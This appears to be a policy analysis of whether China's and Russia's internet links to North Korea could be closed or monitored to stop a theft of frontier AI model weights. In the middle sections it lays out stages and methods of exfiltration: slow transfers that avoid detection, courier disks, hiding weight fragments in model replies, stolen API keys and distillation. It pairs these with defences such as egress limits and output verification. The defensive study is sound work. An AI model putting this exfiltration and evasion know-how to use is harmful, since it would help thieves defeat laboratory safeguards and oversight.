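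It is unknown how many of the elite hackers are in the same position, and the published traces can't show the proportion. Researchers notice a careless operator on a Star JV address because the address points to North Korea. They are likely to miss a careful operator in the same building, or one in Shenyang whose address looks like any other in China. SecurityScorecard and Kudelski Security have established that some attackers were still using North Korean addresses in 2025 and 2026, so the older view that nearly all of them operate from abroad looks too strong.

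Hackers and IT workers in North Korea who lost their connection could resume work from another country, but they would need permission to enter, housing, and minders to keep them from defecting. Most would presumably go to China or Russia, where the large majority of North Korea's IT workers abroad already are. If China and Russia closed the links but still let these people in, the hackers would lose some time and North Korea would pay for the move. If both countries also refused them entry, hundreds of IT workers and an unknown number of hackers would have to find a smaller host country or a satellite connection.

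## Whether a theft of model weights would need the links

North Korea is not publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading AI model, so one has to infer the links' role from what such a theft would involve. The thieves would have to get into a network that holds the weights, copy the file out and store it on a computer abroad. They might then bring it to North Korea, and they would need hardware to run it. The table shows what China Unicom and TransTeleCom could achieve at each stage if they acted together.

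| Stage | Closing both links | Watching both links | Who could do more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Delays operators in North Korea until others take over | May reveal the break-in while there is time to stop it | The laboratory and its suppliers |
| Copying the file out | Does nothing to a copy already under way | May reveal the operator's commands, but not the file | The laboratory |
| Holding it abroad | Does nothing | Reveals the server only if someone in North Korea connects to it | The company that hosts the server |
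| Bringing it home | Delays it until a courier arrives with a disk | May reveal a large transfer | Nobody, in practice |
| Running it | Does nothing if the hardware is in North Korea or the operator is abroad | May reveal connections to a rented computer | Companies that sell or rent AI chips |

### Getting in and copying the file

Breaking into a well-defended company can take months. According to Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, the hackers behind the Bybit theft first spent months working on a single administrator at Safe{Wallet}, one of the exchange's suppliers. If someone in Pyongyang spent that long inside an AI laboratory's network, their commands would cross Star JV's links every working day. A carrier that recognised the commands could warn the laboratory before the weights were copied, which is the only stage at which the links could prevent the loss.

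Detecting a theft by watching the links would take some luck, since most operators hide behind a VPN, but watching the links would help more than closing them. Nobody could time a brief shutdown well without already knowing about the break-in, and a long one would give North Korea time to move the work abroad. A North Korean IT worker who had taken a job at a laboratory or one of its contractors under a false name would not have to break in.

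The file would probably go from the laboratory to a rented server or a commercial storage service without crossing North Korea's links, much as the data stolen from software developers went to Dropbox. If both carriers cut North Korea off during the transfer, the copying would continue, because it doesn't require the operator to stay online. The thieves could send the file directly to a North Korean address, but that would show the victim who they were and gain them nothing.

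The company hosting the file abroad could delete it if somebody told the company what it was. By then the thieves may have made other copies, which would not depend on North Korea's links either.

### Bringing the file to North Korea

The speed of the links matters only if the thieves want to move the stolen weights into North Korea. How much it matters depends on the size of the file, which is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, give a rough guide to that size. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, and Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion. Their developers published most of the weights at one byte each, so the files come to roughly 0.7 and 1 terabyte. The leading American laboratories don't publish the sizes of their models, which could be several times larger.

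The transfer time in seconds is 8 × the file size in bytes ÷ the speed in bits per second. For one terabyte at 10 megabits per second, that gives

8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

| File size | 10 megabits per second | 100 megabits per second | 1,000 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 terabytes | 6.5 days | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
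| 5 terabytes | 46 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours |

These are minimum times, because they assume nobody else is using the line. North Korea's actual capacity is unknown. If the 2014 estimate of 2.5 gigabits per second was right and still holds, a terabyte would take about 53 minutes to transfer. A carrier could slow the transfer, but only a severe limit would delay it enough to matter. To stretch it to a year, the two carriers would have to hold the whole country to about a quarter of a megabit per second, which is hardly different from cutting it off.

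Here too, monitoring the links is more promising than slowing them. So few people in North Korea use the internet that a terabyte arriving within a day or two would probably stand out. The carrier could report the transfer, which might alert a laboratory that hadn't noticed the theft. The thieves could make the transfer less obvious by spreading it over a longer period. Over 90 days, a terabyte needs only about one megabit per second.

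The thieves could also carry the weights to North Korea on a memory card instead of sending them over the links. One-terabyte cards the size of a fingernail have been on sale since 2019. A courier who takes a day to reach Pyongyang with a full card delivers the data as fast as a 93-megabit-per-second link would, and leaves no network record. China and Russia control the land borders as well as the cables, but border guards can't realistically find something that small, and the Vienna Convention forbids them to open a diplomatic bag.

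North Korea may not want to bring stolen weights into the country. It could transfer them to a buyer from a server in a third country, or use the model abroad itself.

### Running the model

A computer that runs a model quickly has to hold all the weights in the memory of its AI chips. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, has 141 gigabytes. A machine with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which fits a one-terabyte model with little to spare for the calculations. One such machine could serve a small team of hackers. Running thousands of copies at once, as the AI companies do, would take far more machines.

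North Korea can afford to rent chips for AI. Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Part of the haul has since been frozen, but renting eight chips for a year at $4 an hour each, a price chosen only for illustration, would cost about $280,000, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount stolen. Sanctions would make it harder to pay for the chips openly, but North Korean IT workers already rent servers and take jobs under other people's names.

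An operator in Pyongyang who runs the model on a rented machine in another country needs an internet connection, but a slow one is enough because a question and its answer are a few kilobytes of text. Closing the links would lock that operator out, but a colleague in Dandong, China, could take over with the same password. If the machine were in Pyongyang, the model would run without an internet connection, and closing the links would only keep it from reaching targets abroad from there.

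### Limiting what can leave the laboratory

Limiting transfer speeds does far more good at the laboratory than at the North Korean border, because any copy stolen over the network has to leave the laboratory, whoever the thieves are and wherever they send it. Slowing North Korea's links affects only one possible destination, after the theft has already succeeded.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose such a limit in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force that includes engineers from the leading laboratories. A laboratory would keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", groups of computers at a single site that run only approved software. The enclaves would sit inside a larger network with no connection to the internet. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how much data could leave per day, so that even an undetected thief couldn't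 get the weights out in a useful time. Any transfer above the limit would have to leave on an encrypted disk.

At a quarter of a megabit per second, the rate at which a terabyte would take a year to send, a laboratory could send out about 2.7 gigabytes a day. That might be enough for a model that only its own researchers use, which is the case the draft mainly considers. It wouldn't be enough for a popular chatbot, because companies that run them often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. The draft suggests reducing the output by, for example, removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. It also acknowledges that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output, and that it could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

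In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a way to check the replies of models that do serve the public for hidden data. They considered a thief who controls the computer that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. A language model picks each word partly at random, using randomness that a computer generates from a starting number, or seed. A separate, trusted computer that knows the seed can run the model again and check whether it produces the same reply. The two replies don't always match, because of small differences between machines, and this leaves the thief a little room to hide data.

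With a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen, the room left for hiding stolen data was less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. A laboratory that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then lose at most about 5 gigabytes daily, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The researchers tested the method only on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, and it doesn't help if the thief finds a copy of the weights somewhere else.

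Five gigabytes a day is less than half a megabit per second, so even a badly throttled link to Pyongyang could carry the file as fast as it left a laboratory that limited the thief to that rate. Slowing the link would therefore add nothing if the laboratory had already slowed the thief. If it had not, the thief would have the whole file on a server abroad within hours.

Neither method stops someone from carrying a disk out of the building. The SL5 draft deals with that separately, through vetting, a ban on wireless devices and a rule that nobody works alone near the most sensitive machines. The number of copies also matters. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer.

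Limiting a link's speed would not protect some of what a laboratory knows, because it fits in a small file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers methods for improving AI systems, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation. A two-megabyte document describing one would cross a 10-megabit-per-second link in under two seconds.

### How well the laboratories protect their weights

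The usual scale for security against the theft of model weights comes from a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct attack methods in it. The scale has five security levels, which Rinberg and colleagues define roughly as follows.

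| Level | Whom a laboratory at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading hacking institutions |
| SL5 | Most of those institutions' top-priority operations |

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been assessed at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, the company had said that security for its more capable models was not good enough. It treated sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who combine previously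 unknown software flaws, as beyond what its safeguards could handle, and said that no other leading developer could handle them either.

To improve their security, OpenAI and Anthropic would need to isolate systems from outside networks and restrict employees' access, said Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. These measures could slow the development of new models. The SL5 task force wants laboratories to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, and says they must start planning the buildings and hardware now. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the companies' safety plans, saw no details that would make the plans credible.

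It is unclear where North Korea belongs on RAND's scale. Its hackers work for a government and have stolen more than any criminal gang, so a laboratory at SL3 shouldn't count on stopping them. But many of their best-known thefts began with a fake recruiter or a message to the right employee rather than a rare software flaw, and SL3 is supposed to protect against some such deception. The SL5 draft describes an attacker with 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and access built up over decades. North Korea could now find the money, but probably not the experts or the access.

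The gap may also narrow without any effort by North Korea. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national programme to reach the top security level, partly because AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources.

Weak security at a laboratory makes a warning from the links during a break-in more valuable, because the laboratory has few other defenses. It doesn't add to the value of closing the links, because the easier it is to get the file out of the laboratory, the less time the thieves spend on the part of the work that might need a connection from Pyongyang.

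### What North Korea is known to want from AI

The best evidence about North Korean hackers and AI models comes from a server that Kimsuky used to control its malware. Genians studied the server's logs for months and published the results on August 10, 2026, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). The three programs for running models locally showed signs of use. Ollama had created the key files it generates when first started, and GPT4All had a database that lets a model answer questions from the user's own documents. Genians pointed out that a group with a large store of stolen documents could use this to find the valuable ones.

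The hackers had also collected software for building AI agents and for running models on graphics chips, but the same folders held beginners' tutorials saved from Korean blogs. Somebody was also translating questions into English with Google Translate and pasting them into ChatGPT. Genians found no training data and no models that the group had trained. The group uses other developers' models, so a finished set of weights would be more useful to it than a laboratory's research notes. But the logs contain no sign that it was trying to steal one.

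There is less evidence about their targets. Collins (2026) reports that North Korea accounted for almost half of all attacks on the technology industry, but that figure doesn't show how many of the victims were AI companies or their suppliers. An IT worker who takes a job at an AI company may want only the salary, though the job could still give them a way to reach the weights later.

In April 2026, Recorded Future made the fullest case for worrying about North Korea. It argued that the country doesn't need to build the most advanced AI. Making its existing hackers 20 to 30 percent more productive would be enough, because they would steal more cryptocurrency and so bring in more money for missiles. It listed three ways in: a contractor who misuses a real login, an operative hired under a false identity, and a break-in at a supplier. North Korea has long experience with the second and third.

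This is a good argument that North Korea would like to use a leading model, but a weaker one that it would go to the trouble of stealing the weights, since a hacker can get much of the same help from a paid account or a free model. The main reason to steal the weights is that the developer can't then refuse a request or close the account. In the misuse cases that Anthropic (2026) reported for December 2025 to August 2026, the attackers all used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have safeguards against harmful hacking tasks. If those safeguards hold, a hacker who wants the strongest model without them would have to steal it.

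### Stolen access to Claude Mythos

The event that prompted Recorded Future's argument was a theft of access, not of weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that it offered only to selected partners. The Next Web reported that a small group on the chat service Discord was using it the same day. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's web address, partly from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. No one in the group had a known tie to North Korea, and the group apparently didn't use the model for attacks.

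Anthropic later described what was probably the same incident in a report covered by The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model, and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

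The 90 minutes show how stolen access differs from stolen weights. Someone with the weights has the model for good, but someone with a stolen key has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer can look at the requests and cancel the key. Stolen access therefore also depends more on a working connection. If both carriers closed their links, an operator in Pyongyang could no longer use a stolen key from there. But the developer can stop that operator faster and more easily by cancelling the key, which also stops the colleague in China.

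A thief with access to a model can also copy some of its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies say Chinese AI companies do this systematically to American models. A million answers of about 4,000 bytes each come to 4 gigabytes, which would take 53 minutes to download at 10 megabits per second. North Korea would find the training much harder than the download, since Kimsuky, at least, showed no sign of having trained a model. The developer is again better placed than a carrier to stop the copying, because it can see a million questions arriving and close the accounts that send them.

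## Why China and Russia have not used the links as pressure

China or Russia could threaten to close the links to deter a theft of model weights, although closing them would do little once a theft had begun. There is no public evidence that either government has made such a threat, over AI or anything else. In December 2014, when China Unicom was still North Korea's only carrier, the United States asked China to act against North Korean hackers, and China did not agree.

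### What Washington asked for in 2014

American officials made three requests of China on December 18, 2014, the day before President Obama publicly blamed North Korea for the Sony hack. They asked it to block North Korea's access to routers and servers on Chinese soil, expel North Korean hackers living in China, and press Kim Jong Un's government to stop attacking American companies, according to The Washington Post's *China reluctant to join U.S. in punishing North Korea over cyberattacks* (2014). Another official described the aim as "a blocking action, something that would cripple their efforts to carry out attacks", in a New York Times story that also ran as Business Standard's *US asks China to help rein in Korean hackers*.

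The attack on Sony appeared to have passed through China and then through servers in Singapore, Thailand and Bolivia, so Washington contacted those countries too. The officials admitted that blocking North Korea's access would intrude on Chinese sovereignty. They also hoped the case might lead to agreed rules for cyberspace. By some accounts, they had in mind something like the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which countries cooperate to stop shipments of nuclear materials and other weapons. But the Times pointed out that North Korea can reroute an attack far more easily than a cargo ship.

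On December 21, 2014, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Secretary of State John Kerry by phone that China opposed anyone using facilities in one country to attack another, according to China Daily's *China against all forms of cyber attacks, cyberterrorism* (2014). North Korea's internet failed the next day. On December 23 Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that Beijing had seen no proof of who attacked Sony and that Washington and Pyongyang should talk to each other. She also called reports that China was involved in the outage "irresponsible", according to The Jerusalem Post's *China says reports it helped cut off North Korea's Internet 'irresponsible'*. China Daily's *China urges restraint over alleged Sony hacking* (2014) reported that she added on December 24 that China needed complete facts before it could judge, because cyber attacks tend to be anonymous and to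 cross borders.

The United States imposed financial sanctions on North Korea's arms industry on January 2. In Reuters' *China urges "relevant parties" to avoid tension on Korean peninsula* (2015), Hua responded that the relative stability on the peninsula had "not come easy" and asked everyone to act with caution. An anonymous source had told Bloomberg Businessweek that China would start its own investigation of the hack, but no findings are publicly known.

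Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, saw one hopeful sign in Hua twice repeating China's objection to attacks launched from facilities in another country. In *Will China Pressure North Korea on the Sony Hack?*, he wrote that she was probably referring to North Korean hackers in China, some of whom reportedly worked from the Chilbosan hotel in Shenyang. He thought China was unlikely to close the hotel soon but might have been letting Pyongyang know that it could. If he was right, the closest China came to a public threat in this affair was about the hotel, not the internet link.

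The United States also asked at a bad time. In May 2014 it had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in protest. In October a senior Chinese diplomat, Yang Jiechi, told Kerry that the United States would have to take "positive actions" before talks could resume. It had taken none by December, and there is no sign that it offered China anything in return for a block.

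### Requests and tips since then

In 2017 the Trump administration was pressing China to end all business with North Korea, which would presumably have included the internet link. The latest UN sanctions at the time dealt mainly with oil and gas and did not require China to cut North Korea's internet access, as Alpeyev noted. After the Russian link appeared, Bryce Boland of FireEye told Bloomberg that Washington could no longer get the country disconnected by pressuring just one government.

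Three days later, on October 4, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for the first session of a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. According to the US State Department's *Department Press Briefing* (2017), the deputy secretary of state hosted the meeting and the attorney general was one of the chairs. The Americans could have raised the link in private, but it isn't known whether they did. No later American request to Beijing about the link is publicly known either.

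There is also no known request to Moscow, so Russia has not publicly refused one. Outside the government, an opinion article carried by Good Morning America, written while Rex Tillerson was secretary of state, urged Washington to "formally request" that Russia watch North Korean traffic for malicious activity. *North Korea is relying on the internet more, creating an opening*, a commentary in C4ISRNET, argued for punishment instead. It said TransTeleCom's connection had helped North Korea's internet use grow, and pointed to an American law that requires sanctions on those who materially support serious cyber attacks.

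More recent approaches to China have been about people and money. Since 2023, members of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team have told China about five cryptocurrency traders who turn stolen coins into cash for North Korea. They supplied photographs, identity cards, bank details and the location of the employer for two of the traders, Ye Dinrong and Tan Yongzhi. They also gave China passport information for another, Wu Huihui, along with details of six bank accounts and evidence of more than a dozen illicit transactions. China did not indicate that it had acted on this information.

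In 2024 one member described four delegations of IT workers to China, again with no sign of a result. One of them, the Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation, operates in Shenyang and Dandong and belongs to North Korea's atomic energy ministry. Another, the Dalian Shepherd Boy Animation Studio, does animation work and had contact with known hackers.

China may have acted on the tips without saying so. The North Korean workers it sent home that year included IT workers, some of whom may have belonged to the four delegations. The Monitoring Team says China sent workers home because it wanted fewer North Korean workers in general. But in early 2025, China still had more North Korean IT workers than any other foreign country.

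Workers who return to North Korea and keep working online have to use the Chinese or Russian link, or a private line from one of those countries. China's expulsions therefore make the links slightly more useful as leverage, whatever the reason for them.

Cambodia responded more visibly to a similar approach. In October and December 2024 three of the Monitoring Team's members complained to its government about Huione Pay, a payment company that had handled money for North Korean hackers. Cambodia's central bank then declined to renew Huione Pay's licence, although the company kept operating. Cambodia probably has more to fear from American financial pressure than China does, so it may not have found the evidence any more convincing.

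### Eight explanations

Analysts and officials have suggested several reasons why China and Russia have not acted, and others follow from how the links work. Most of these reasons, if true, would have effects that outsiders can at least partly check.

| Possible reason | What one would then expect | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea is strategically valuable | Little pressure of any kind, especially when relations are good | Yes |
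| The other government would take over the traffic | China readier to act before October 2017 than after | Yes |
| Carrying the traffic provides intelligence | Links that stay open even during quarrels, and no warnings to victims | Barely |
| It is unclear who is responsible | Action once the evidence is good | Partly |
| Cutting off a country sets a bad precedent | Refusal to cut, but willingness to take narrower steps | Partly |
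| A cut would achieve little | The same, with a preference for steps that work better | Partly |
| The thefts mostly hurt rivals | Action when the victims are Chinese or Russian | Partly |
| North Korea might retaliate | Reluctance to do anything that angers it | Partly |

China wants a stable neighbour and Russia has wanted weapons and soldiers for its war in Ukraine, so both have reasons to avoid a quarrel with Kim. But good relations can't explain why China turned down the American request in 2014. Yuan Shengang, the head of a Beijing security company, told the Post that China's relations with North Korea had been getting worse for two years by then.

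Despite North Korea's value to them, China and Russia have allowed some pressure on it. Both can veto UN sanctions, but in 2017 they let through limits on oil and gas that would hurt the country far more than losing its internet. This suggests they will pressure North Korea over nuclear weapons but don't think hacking is worth it. China may also have little need for another threat. It accounted for 98 percent of North Korea's official foreign trade in 2025, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026), so it could do much more damage by restricting trade than by cutting the China Unicom link.

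If either China or Russia cut its link, the other's could keep North Korea online, and this could be an important reason for their restraint today. It can't be why China refused in 2014, because Russia had no link then. After the Russian link opened, SOFREP speculated that the arrangement suited Beijing, which could appear to pressure North Korea while Moscow relieved the pressure. There is no evidence that the two governments planned this, and each would have had its own reasons to act as it did.

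**Intelligence.** Boland thought the new link would let Russia observe North Korean traffic, which "might help them understand what North Korea is up to". A government that values this intelligence has reason not to cut the link or warn victims, since a warning would reveal that it was watching. Both carriers' behaviour is consistent with this explanation, but it would look the same from outside if neither had ever examined the traffic.

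Better evidence of North Korea's responsibility would probably remove an excuse for China's inaction without changing its decision. China's doubts about the 2014 Sony attack were reasonable, because an address may belong to a relay rather than the attacker, as the Chinese scholar Shen Yi told the Post. But *China's Position on the Sony Attack* (Wilson, 2015), a staff report for a US congressional commission, noted that China had also refused to blame North Korea for bombarding a South Korean island in 2010, when nobody doubted who had fired. China could also have checked the later tips itself. Its police can visit an address in Dandong or look up a bank account without having to trust an American intelligence report.

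China had good reason to avoid setting a precedent for disconnecting a country over an accusation from Washington. Wilson argued that if China accepted an American "redline" in cyberspace, it would be endorsing a rule it had no part in writing. That reason may be even stronger now that American regulators are considering whether to bar American carriers from connecting with Chinese ones. It explains why China refused to cut the link, but not why it didn't respond to the tips, since arresting a money launderer sets no precedent for cutting off a country.

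China and Russia may believe that cutting the links would achieve little, and they would probably be right. By early 2018 analysts had identified ten countries, including China, India and Kenya, where North Koreans were probably living and earning illicit money, according to Recorded Future's *North Korea's Ruling Elite Adapt Internet Behavior to Foreign Scrutiny*. A small effect would also explain why Washington seems to have stopped asking about the links and now gives China names and bank accounts. But if China wanted to hinder the hackers and only doubted that a cut would work, it would act against the cash traders, on whom the hackers depend much more than on the links. The Monitoring Team found that North Korea had laundered money through at least 15 Chinese banks.

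China and Russia may have had little reason to use the links as pressure because most of the large thefts have hurt foreign companies, and Chinese brokers have earned commissions from them. But North Korea has also targeted both countries. A North Korean group called Konni has spied on Russian officials since at least 2012, yet Russia gave North Korea an internet link in 2017. In October and November 2023, workers from the Mangyongdae company got jobs under false pretences with a Chinese regional hospital network, which put patients' data at risk. China expelled many workers the following year, but no evidence links the expulsions to this case. Neither case did as much damage as the Binance theft, so we don't know how Beijing or Moscow would react to an attack that damaging.

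North Korea might retaliate with cyber attacks, a danger that American officials took seriously in 2014. One told the Times that "we live in a giant glass house", meaning that the United States had more to lose from an exchange of cyber attacks than North Korea did. China and Russia also have vulnerable banks and power grids, and the Monitoring Team believes that North Korea's hackers are approaching the skill of China's and Russia's. But China has expelled North Korean workers and approved oil sanctions without any publicly known retaliation. North Korea also does almost all its trade with China, so attacking it would be a big risk.

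None of the eight explanations in the table accounts for the whole record. In 2014, China's poor relations with Washington, which the table doesn't include, and its habit of not blaming North Korea for anything may have been enough to explain its inaction. Since 2017, the second carrier, TransTeleCom, has been another obstacle, and a cut has become less useful as more of the work has moved abroad. Intelligence may matter more than any of these, but outsiders can't tell.

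### Why neither gains by cutting alone

An example with invented numbers illustrates why the second carrier matters. Suppose a government that cuts its link loses 2 points because it damages its relations with Pyongyang and can no longer see the traffic. If only one government cuts, North Korea moves its traffic to the other link and hacking continues as before. The government that kept its link open gains 1 point, because it now sees all the traffic and Kim owes it a favour. If both cut, hacking becomes somewhat harder, which is worth 1 point to each.

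The first number in each cell is China's result and the second is Russia's.

| | Russia keeps its link open | Russia cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **China keeps its link open** | 0, 0 | 1, −2 |
| **China cuts** | −2, 1 | −1, −1 |

China does better by keeping its link open whatever Russia does. If Russia keeps its link open, China's payoff is 0 for staying open and −2 for cutting. If Russia cuts, China's payoff is 1 for staying open and −1 for cutting. The same is true for Russia. Even a binding agreement to cut both links would leave each country worse off than it is now, with a payoff of −1 instead of 0.

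Now suppose that North Korea is about to steal the weights of a model that its hackers could turn on Chinese and Russian targets, and that cutting both links would be worth 4 points to each government instead of 1. If both cut, each ends up with 4 − 2 = 2 points, which is better than the present 0. Neither would then want to reopen its link, because a government that kept its link open while the other cut would get only 1 point. But a government that cut alone would still lose 2 points, so each would need to be confident that the other would follow.

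More generally, let *B* be what a joint cut is worth to each government:

- If *B* is below 2, neither wants a joint cut.
- If *B* is between 2 and 3, both would gain from an agreement, but each would gain more by breaking it.
- If *B* is above 3, an agreement would hold without enforcement, provided that each trusted the other to start.

In 2014 China was the only carrier, so it could act without anyone else's cooperation and needed a benefit of just over 2 points to justify a cut. The Russian link raised the threshold for a stable cut to 3 points and required the two governments to trust each other. Each could check part of the other's behaviour. Public BGP records would show if TransTeleCom took over routes that China Unicom had dropped, but they would not show a private line.

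*B* depends on how much harm a cut would prevent, so it can be small even if the stolen model would be dangerous. Suppose that closing both links lowered the chance of a successful theft by five percentage points. For *B* to exceed 3, the theft would have to harm each government by more than 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 points, or 30 times what it loses by cutting. Even five percentage points may be too high an estimate, because little of a theft needs the links.

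A quiet warning to the laboratory is much easier to justify. If the warning did the government half a point of harm and lowered the chance of a theft by the same five percentage points, it would be worthwhile for any theft that would do the government more than 10 points of harm. Either government could also give the warning without the other's help, as long as the hackers were using its link.

*B* could also be negative, because Beijing or Moscow might want a copy of the weights. North Korea already tries to sell what it steals. In 2024 its hackers offered data from NASA and others to Stormous, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, according to the Monitoring Team. A leading American model would interest far more powerful buyers. North Korea also doesn't need to steal Chinese models that anyone can download, so its most likely victims are American companies. China and Russia would see the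 theft as a threat only if they expected North Korea's use of the model to do more harm than their own use of it would do good.

### The case that restraint serves China

In *Why China Needs to Rein in North Korea's Hackers*, Brooks (2016), then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argued that China was harming its own interests by tolerating North Korean hackers. Brooks wrote that North Korea had sent its hackers to better-connected places, above all China, because its home network was weak, and that news reports about them were so common that the Chinese government surely knew.

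But China had agreed with the United States, Britain, Germany and the G20 that governments should not let hackers use their territory to damage other countries' critical infrastructure. In December 2015 President Xi Jinping had also demanded that governments keep control over the networks and data inside their borders. Foreign hackers working freely from Chinese hotels made both positions less credible. Brooks argued that stopping them would give China more influence over the rules for cyberspace and make its claims to sovereignty more believable.

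Brooks also thought the hackers were making the Korean peninsula less safe. In December 2014 somebody broke into the networks of a South Korean nuclear power plant from an address in Liaoning, the Chinese province next to North Korea. Social media accounts associated with North Korea later threatened to shut down the reactors. An accident there, or a military response to one, would have been a problem for China too.

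Some people in China agreed with parts of this. Shen Yi said that a "responsible big power" should help the United States track down the attacker, and Yuan saw a growing sense in China that the major powers needed to cooperate against cyberterrorism. At the time, their government was saying it had seen no proof.

Little in the ten years since then supports Brooks's hope that China might be "ready to move away from its policy of tolerance". The best evidence for it is the expulsions of 2024, but they seem to have been part of a wider reduction in North Korean labour. Tolerance has also probably harmed China's reputation less than Brooks thought, since a government can ignore a promise for a long time if the countries that complain are ones it already disagrees with. China has gained influence over international rules without changing the policy.

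The safety argument has held up better, and it applies to AI. Hackers using a stolen model without safeguards might cause an accident that neither they nor Kim intended, and it could happen in a Chinese hospital or near the Chinese border. If Beijing believed this, it would have a reason to act other than pleasing Washington. However, Brooks wanted China to act against the hackers on its territory and did not propose cutting the link. Starting with the hackers in China also makes more sense today, because there are probably more North Korean IT workers in China than in North Korea, although the Monitoring Team's estimates for the two overlap.

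### Could there be pressure that nobody sees?

China or Russia may have put pressure on North Korea in private. Cutting the links would show up in BGP records within minutes, but a threat to cut them would leave no technical trace, and if it worked, it would never have to be carried out. Beijing also often acts quietly. It didn't publicise the 2024 expulsions, which are known because a member of the Monitoring Team reported them.

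U.S. officials have also wanted discretion. In 2014 one told the Times that the aim was to find steps that "the North Koreans will notice" without making Kim lose face and feel forced to respond. If China had agreed to help, the two governments might well have kept it secret.

If China or Russia pressed North Korea to end large thefts, the pressure failed, since North Korea has stolen more in 2026 than in any earlier year. They might have asked for something narrower, such as leaving their own banks alone. That would fit the small number of known Chinese and Russian victims, but the number could also be small because the biggest cryptocurrency exchanges are in other countries, or because Chinese and Russian companies don't report attacks.

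The evidence is even less helpful for model weights, which North Korea isn't known to have stolen from any leading laboratory. The lack of known thefts is consistent with Beijing having privately forbidden them, but also with North Korea never having tried. Network data can't distinguish between these explanations, though a defector, a leaked document or an intercepted conversation could.

### Closer ties in late 2026

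Recent events suggest that China is moving further away from using the link as pressure. Xi visited Pyongyang in June 2026. On December 1 Kim arrived in Beijing for the first formal state visit by a North Korean leader since 1982, according to The News International's *North Korea hails China summit as capping historic year* (2026). The visit began 33 days after the Binance theft. In Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi promises "firm support" for Kim's leadership and calls for more cross-border infrastructure. The account does not mention hacking. Neither country's state media mentioned North Korea's nuclear programme, according to The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026), although China has cared about the programme for much longer than it has about cryptocurrency.

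Before the visit, Chinese social media companies had been removing posts about North Korea from Weibo, Rednote and WeChat, three of the country's main platforms, since at least late October (Hou, *North Korea content vanishes from Chinese social media in apparent crackdown*, 2026). By November 25, Weibo was also blocking searches for "Beihan", the Chinese form of a South Korean name for the North that Pyongyang dislikes (Hou, *China appears to have cracked down on another name North Korea disapproves*, 2026). The platforms were still trying to control posts about North Korea on the day Kim arrived, while users joked that he had brought the warm weather (Hou, *Chinese netizens jokingly attribute warm spell to Kim Jong Un's trip*, 2026).

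Nobody has published a government order, so the platforms may have been guessing what Beijing wanted. But three large companies rarely start removing the same kind of material at the same time by chance. If Beijing was behind the removals, it was using its power over the internet to spare Kim embarrassment in the same weeks that the United States was blaming his hackers for the Binance theft.

China also censored domestic reports about the Sony hack in 2014. Wilson took this as a sign that Beijing was not preparing to act against North Korea, since a government planning to act would have little reason to hide the crime from its own public. The same reasoning applies in 2026, but only to public action, because a government that wanted to put private pressure on Kim would also prefer to limit press coverage.

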